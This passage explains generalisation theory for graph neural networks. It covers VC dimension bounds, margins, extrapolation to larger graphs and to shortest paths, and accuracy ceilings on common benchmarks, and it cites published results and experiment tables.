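A network that fits every training graph perfectly can still be wrong on a new graph. The training graphs determine its outputs only for the unfolding trees they contain, and a large enough network can give any outputs for other trees.

### Many networks fit the same graphs

In the 2009 proof, the output function is a table with one entry per tree. The proof requires nothing of trees outside the table. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for layered networks of limited size. For any finite list of trees of depth d, and any choice of one output per tree, some ReLU network gives exactly those outputs. It needs d message-passing layers and two further layers at each node. If no node has more than N neighbours, the labels take c possible values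 and the list contains t trees, its width is at most the larger of

(N + 1)^d × c and 2√t

On unlabelled graphs where no node has more than four neighbours, there are 70 possible trees of depth 2, and a width of 25 is enough to give each of them its own output. If no node in the training graphs has more than three neighbours, the training set contains at most 20 of the 70 trees. For a yes-or-no task, at least 2^50 functions (about 10^15) then agree on all the training graphs and differ elsewhere, and this architecture can represent all of them.

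Any guarantee about new graphs therefore needs a further assumption, either about how they resemble the training graphs or about which of the networks that fit the training data will be selected by training.

### One bound, term by term

Classical learning theory assumes that the training graphs and the new graphs are independent draws from the same distribution. For a network fixed beforehand, the error rate on the training graphs would be a fair estimate of the error rate on new ones. But training selects a network because it does well on those particular graphs, so its error rate there tends to be too low an estimate. To account for this, the theory seeks a bound on the gap between the two error rates that holds for all networks in the class at once.

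The bound depends on how many different sets of answers the class can produce. Its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number D for which there are D graphs such that, for each of the 2^D ways to answer yes or no on them, some network in the class gives those answers. Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, state the resulting bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training graphs, every network in the class satisfies

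error on new graphs ≤ error on training graphs + √(2D ln(eN/D) / N) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

The first term on the right is the measurable error rate. The second accounts for choosing among many networks, and it rises with D and falls as the training set grows. The third covers the risk that the training set is unrepresentative by chance, and is usually small.

With D = 100, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 training graphs, the second term is 0.33 and the third is 0.01. For a network without training errors, the bound guarantees correct answers on at least 65% of new graphs, or 95% with a million training graphs. If D is 1,000 and there are 10,000 training graphs, the second term alone is 0.81, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than that of a coin flip.

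Node tasks fit this setting less well. We can sample each example as a graph, a node in it and a target, much as in the 2009 theorem. But many datasets, such as Cora, are a single large graph, and linked nodes are not independent examples. Several researchers therefore treat the whole graph as fixed and only the choice of which nodes have known targets as random.

### What is the VC dimension of a graph neural network?

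Scarselli, Tsoi and Hagenbuchner bounded the VC dimension of the 2009 network in 2018. *WL meet VC* (Morris, Geerts and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for piecewise polynomial activation functions, it is at most of order W² n log n, where W is the number of weights and n the number of nodes. For 1,000 weights and 20 nodes, this is about 60 million, ignoring a constant factor. Vasileiou and colleagues note that the bounds closely resemble those for recurrent networks, although one might have expected the graph network's more complicated architecture to change them.

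*VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) extends the analysis to layered networks. It also replaces the number of nodes with the number of colours, since nodes of the same colour always have the same state and can count as one. The bound then grows with the square of the total number of colours over all rounds.

Morris and colleagues found the exact VC dimension of networks with L layers and unlimited width. On graphs with at most n nodes and labels made of bits, it equals the largest number of graphs that L rounds of colour refinement can tell apart. A network has to give two graphs the same answer if refinement does not distinguish them, so the VC dimension cannot exceed this number. It reaches this number because a wide enough network can reproduce the colours, and its readout can then assign any answer to each graph.

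Colour refinement distinguishes all 52 unlabelled graphs with up to five nodes, so graph neural networks with enough layers have VC dimension 52 on these graphs. There are about 12 million graphs with ten nodes, and refinement distinguishes most of them. The universal approximation theorems rely on the same ability to assign an arbitrary value to each colour. A class with this ability can also fit any random labels on the distinguishable graphs, so the VC bound is useless unless the training graphs far outnumber the distinguishable ones.

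If the graphs can be any size, the VC dimension is infinite, even for networks with two layers and two numbers per state. Morris and colleagues prove this by storing the answers in the digits of the weights, much as the 2009 proof stores trees in the states. With weights of about b bits, a family of these networks has a VC dimension of exactly b, so the VC dimension grows without bound as the weights get more bits.

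Restricting both the width and the number of colours per graph gives a finite bound. For ReLU networks with W weights, L layers and at most u colours in any one graph, the bound is of order L W log(uW). A network with five layers and 64 numbers per state has 41,345 weights by their formula, so for graphs with 30 colours the bound is about 3 million. The dataset NCI1 contains only 4,110 chemical compounds, yet a network of this depth and width, trained on 90% of them, classified 84.1% of the rest correctly.

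Such a bound is called vacuous, and Vasileiou and colleagues say this of most of the bounds in their survey. Some bounds use the training data instead of the worst case. For example, Garg and colleagues bounded how well a class of networks can fit random answers on the training graphs, and their result was much tighter than the 2018 VC bound.

### The gap between training and test accuracy

Morris and colleagues also trained networks of different widths, all with five layers. ENZYMES contains 600 proteins in six classes.

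| Numbers per state | ENZYMES, training | ENZYMES, test | NCI1, training | NCI1, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.0% | 25.3% | 76.7% | 72.4% |
| 16 | 76.8% | 41.7% | 88.4% | 76.1% |
| 256 | 98.2% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 81.8% |
| 1,024 | 99.8% | 54.3% | 99.8% | 80.5% |

On ENZYMES, the gap between training and test accuracy grows from 6 to 45 points as the networks get wider, in line with the theory. But test accuracy also more than doubles, because the narrow networks could not fit even the training graphs. Increasing the width from 256 to 1,024 numbers gives the network about 16 times as many weights but hardly changes the gap, while the bound keeps growing.

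A second experiment varied the number of layers and compared the gap with the number of graphs that refinement distinguishes. On the Mutagenicity dataset, that number rose from 2,819 with no layers to 4,317 with three, while the gap rose from 1.5 to 16.6 points. Both then levelled off. On the other datasets, the gap followed the number of distinguished graphs less closely. On ENZYMES, a second round of refinement distinguishes no further graphs, but a second layer widened the gap from 14 to 31 points. On MCF-7, the number more than doubled but the gap stayed near zero, probably because these networks never exceeded about 92% accuracy even on the training graphs.

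### How far apart are the classes?

The pattern labels of Bouritsas and colleagues let a network distinguish more graphs. This worsens the bound based on the number of distinguishable graphs, yet the labels often improved test results. Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, explain this by the distance between the classes.

Suppose a network turns each graph into a vector, and a flat boundary separates the vectors of the two classes. If all vectors lie in a ball of radius r and the classes are at least 2λ apart, where λ is called the margin, then the VC dimension is of order r²/λ², regardless of how many components the vectors have. This result covers only networks that act as linear classifiers in this sense, and Franks and colleagues point out that the upper bound fails for networks in general.

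On this account, extra power helps if it moves the classes apart and hurts if it moves them together. Franks and colleagues construct examples of both. In one, colour refinement tells all the graphs apart after one round, but the colours don't help predict the class of a new graph. Trained networks scored 48% to 49% on test graphs of 16 to 128 nodes, no better than guessing. After the researchers labelled the nodes that lie on a certain pattern, the score rose to 100%.

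The evidence from real data is mixed. A linear classifier that received the number of nodes of each colour had a test accuracy of 34.1% on ENZYMES and 68.1% on PROTEINS. Adding labels for rings of three and four nodes raised test accuracy to 40.6% on ENZYMES but lowered it to 65.2% on PROTEINS. Training accuracy on PROTEINS rose from 79.9% to 90.5%, so the classifier used the added information to fit the training graphs in a way that did not generalise to the test graphs. The margin on PROTEINS shrank from 0.090 to 0.056, as the theory would predict, but it also shrank slightly on ENZYMES, from 0.023 to 0.020, where test accuracy improved.

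Franks and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the data and with infinitely small training steps, training a network without activation functions leads to the largest possible margin. It is an open question whether this also holds for the networks people use.

### Larger graphs than in training

All these bounds assume that new graphs come from the same distribution as the training graphs. Training on small graphs and applying the network to large ones breaks this assumption. The reason for doing so is often that many optimisation problems can be solved exactly in a reasonable time only on small graphs, so only those graphs can supply training targets.

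Yehudai and colleagues show that whether a learned function holds on larger graphs depends less on the number of nodes than on the unfolding trees. Suppose a network with d layers can solve a task that assigns one number to each graph, and every large graph contains at least one node whose unfolding tree of depth d never occurs in the small graphs. Then another network, with at most d + 3 layers, solves the task perfectly on the small graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on all the large ones.

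Training can reach such a solution even in a simple case. Suppose a network counts edges by computing a × (number of nodes) + b × (sum of all degrees). The right weights are a = 0 and b = 1/2, because every edge adds 2 to the sum of the degrees. If every node in the training graphs has three neighbours, all weights with a + 3b = 1.5 fit perfectly. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 ends at a = 0.15 and b = 0.45. The trained network is right on graphs of any size in which every node has three neighbours, but on a graph of 100 nodes with 20 neighbours each, it outputs 915 instead of 1,000. Gradient descent from a random starting point reaches the right weights with probability zero.

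In this example, choosing whichever weights fit and have the smallest sum of absolute values would give the right answer. Yehudai and colleagues show that neither this rule nor minimising the sum of squares works in general.

The researchers labelled random graphs with the outputs of a fixed random network and trained a second network to reproduce them. This guaranteed that a solution for all sizes existed. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, with each pair of nodes joined with probability 0.3. The error was almost zero on new graphs of that size, but it grew steadily on graphs of up to 150 nodes with the same probability, where nodes have more neighbours. When the researchers lowered the probability to keep the average number of neighbours the same, the network did much better on large graphs. Deeper networks performed worse when the graph size changed, which fits the theory because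 deeper trees differ more.

They then trained on the smallest half of the graphs in seven real datasets and tested on the largest tenth. The second column of the table shows how much the trees differ between small and large graphs, from 0 (the same trees, equally often) to 1 (no tree in common).

| Dataset | Difference in trees | Accuracy, small graphs | Accuracy, large graphs | Large graphs, with pretraining |
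|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 1.00 | 56.5% | 41.1% | 44.0% |
| Twitch | 1.00 | 69.7% | 60.5% | 64.5% |
| IMDB-B | 0.99 | 63.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% |
| PROTEINS | 0.48 | 75.4% | 76.0% | 84.7% |
| NCI1 | 0.16 | 75.5% | 65.9% | 67.8% |
| NCI109 | 0.16 | 78.4% | 68.9% | 74.8% |
| DD | 0.15 | 71.1% | 76.3% | 74.9% |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points on five datasets and rose on the other two. The difference in trees does not predict the size of the drop. That difference is three times as large for PROTEINS as for NCI1, yet accuracy fell on NCI1 but not on PROTEINS. New trees make failure possible, but the outcome also depends on the task and on how the network processes those trees.

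The last column shows the results of a partial remedy: before the main training, the network learned to predict how often each label occurs at each level of a node's unfolding tree. Because this task needs no external targets, the pretraining can include the large graphs. Average accuracy on large graphs rose from 63.5% to 67.5%.

Vasileiou and colleagues also describe positive results for graphs sampled from a single graphon, a continuous model that sets how likely nodes of different kinds are to be linked. These results therefore assume that large graphs resemble small ones.

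### A guarantee for every size

For shortest paths, a proof covers all sizes without such an assumption. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, train a network to compute each node's distance from a source along at most K edges, where every edge has a length. The Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by repeating one step K times:

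d_v ← minimum of d_v and all d_u + w_(u,v), for the neighbours u of v

Here d_v is the shortest distance to v found so far and w_(u,v) is the length of the edge between u and v. The network also takes a minimum over neighbours, so with suitable weights it reproduces the algorithm exactly.

The simplest version has one layer and five weights:

x_v ← ReLU(c × min ReLU(a x_u + b w_(u,v) + s) + t)

The minimum is taken over v and its neighbours, and the length from v to itself is 0. With positive a, b and c, the network computes one step of the algorithm if ca = cb = 1 and cs + t = 0. Eight paths of one or two edges are enough to enforce these conditions. If the error at every node of these paths is below ε/20, the output on every graph is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the right value, plus or minus ε.

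Larger networks have room to store exceptions, so Nerem and colleagues add a penalty for every weight that is not zero:

loss = average absolute error + η × (number of non-zero weights)

The algorithm needs mL + mK + K non-zero weights in a network with L layers, each of which contains two small networks of m layers. For K = L = m = 2, that is 10 weights. The proof uses a few small training graphs that no network with fewer weights can fit. A network whose loss is close to the lowest possible must therefore use exactly this number, which leaves only a chain of multiplications around each minimum the network computes. More training graphs, all paths, then force these multiplications to have nearly the right values. If the loss is within ε of its lowest value, and η and ε are small enough, the relative error at every node of every graph is at most Mε, where M is the number of nodes in the training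 set that the source can reach.

Gradient descent cannot work directly with a count of non-zero weights. In the experiments, the penalty was the sum of their absolute values instead, and K was 2. On test graphs that included complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, the error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. A second test used sparse random graphs with five neighbours per node on average, and also ran the network three times in a row to cover six steps:

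| Error | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Two steps, penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Six steps, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| Six steps, penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

The error over two steps does not grow with the size of the graph, even without the penalty. This agrees with the findings of Yehudai and colleagues, since the number of neighbours per node stays the same as the graph grows.

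A solution for all sizes also existed when Yehudai and colleagues trained one random network to imitate another, so its existence doesn't explain why the two results differ. In the shortest-path case, the penalty rules out networks that treat unseen trees as special cases, and only one of the remaining functions fits the training graphs. The researchers had to know the algorithm in advance for both steps. Nobody has a comparable list of training graphs for predicting whether a molecule is toxic.

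### Does more separating power help on real data?

On many benchmarks, colour refinement distinguishes nearly all non-isomorphic graphs. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, checked eleven common datasets. In eight of them, a single round distinguished every graph from all the graphs not isomorphic to it. In MUTAG, one round did this for only 32% of the graphs, but three rounds did it for 96%. Kemper and colleagues found similar results on seven benchmarks in 2025.

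Zopf also computed the highest accuracy any message-passing network could reach, by giving all graphs with the same colours the most common answer among them. With zero rounds, the colours are just the node labels, so the ceiling in that case applies to models that ignore the edges.

| Dataset | Ceiling after one round | Ceiling without edges |
|---|---|---|
| DD | 100% | 100% |
| ENZYMES | 100% | 81.3% |
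| NCI1 | 99.5% | 91.3% |
| PROTEINS | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| MUTAG | 95.7% | 93.1% |
| IMDB-B | 88.6% | 60.6% |
| IMDB-M | 63.3% | 44.1% |

The ceilings for the two IMDB datasets are low because many of the graphs are duplicates, and copies of the same graph often have different correct labels. Only 42% of the graphs in IMDB-B and 19% in IMDB-M are unique. Message passing is not the cause, since no deterministic network could exceed these ceilings, however many graphs it can distinguish.

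Morris and colleagues measured test accuracies of at most 63% on ENZYMES and 84% on NCI1. Both are below even the ceiling without edges, so the networks fall short for reasons other than separating power. Training is one reason, since a one-layer sum network reached only 88.1% accuracy on its NCI109 training graphs, where the ceiling is 99.7%.

However, a high ceiling is weak evidence that a model suits a task. DD has 89 node labels, so almost every protein has its own combination of label counts. A lookup table of these combinations would reach 100% even if the answers were random, but it would not help classify a new protein.

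Zopf concludes that when more expressive networks score higher on such data, their expressive power is probably not the cause. Labels for small rings did improve the results on ENZYMES, even though refinement already distinguishes all the graphs there, and the networks that did well on Kemper and colleagues' ring task had also received the rings in advance. In both cases, the added information makes a useful property easy to detect, whereas an ordinary network would have to learn it from a limited number of examples.

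Such comparisons are unreliable because the older datasets are small. MUTAG has 188 graphs, so when a tenth are held back for testing, a single graph changes the accuracy by about 5 points. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on ENZYMES, the standard deviation over five runs was up to 9 points, more than the whole gain from ring labels. *BREC*, the collection of deliberately difficult graphs, avoids the problem of benchmarks whose graphs are too easy to tell apart. But it measures only whether a network can tell graphs apart, and experiments by Franks and colleagues show that a network can do this and still do no better than guessing on new graphs.

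*Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* argues that the theory of graph neural networks concentrates too much on colour refinement, and calls for finer measures of expressive power and for work on training and generalisation. Vasileiou and colleagues write that it is still an open problem when more expressive power improves generalisation, and note that the margin results cover only the case where a flat boundary separates the classes.
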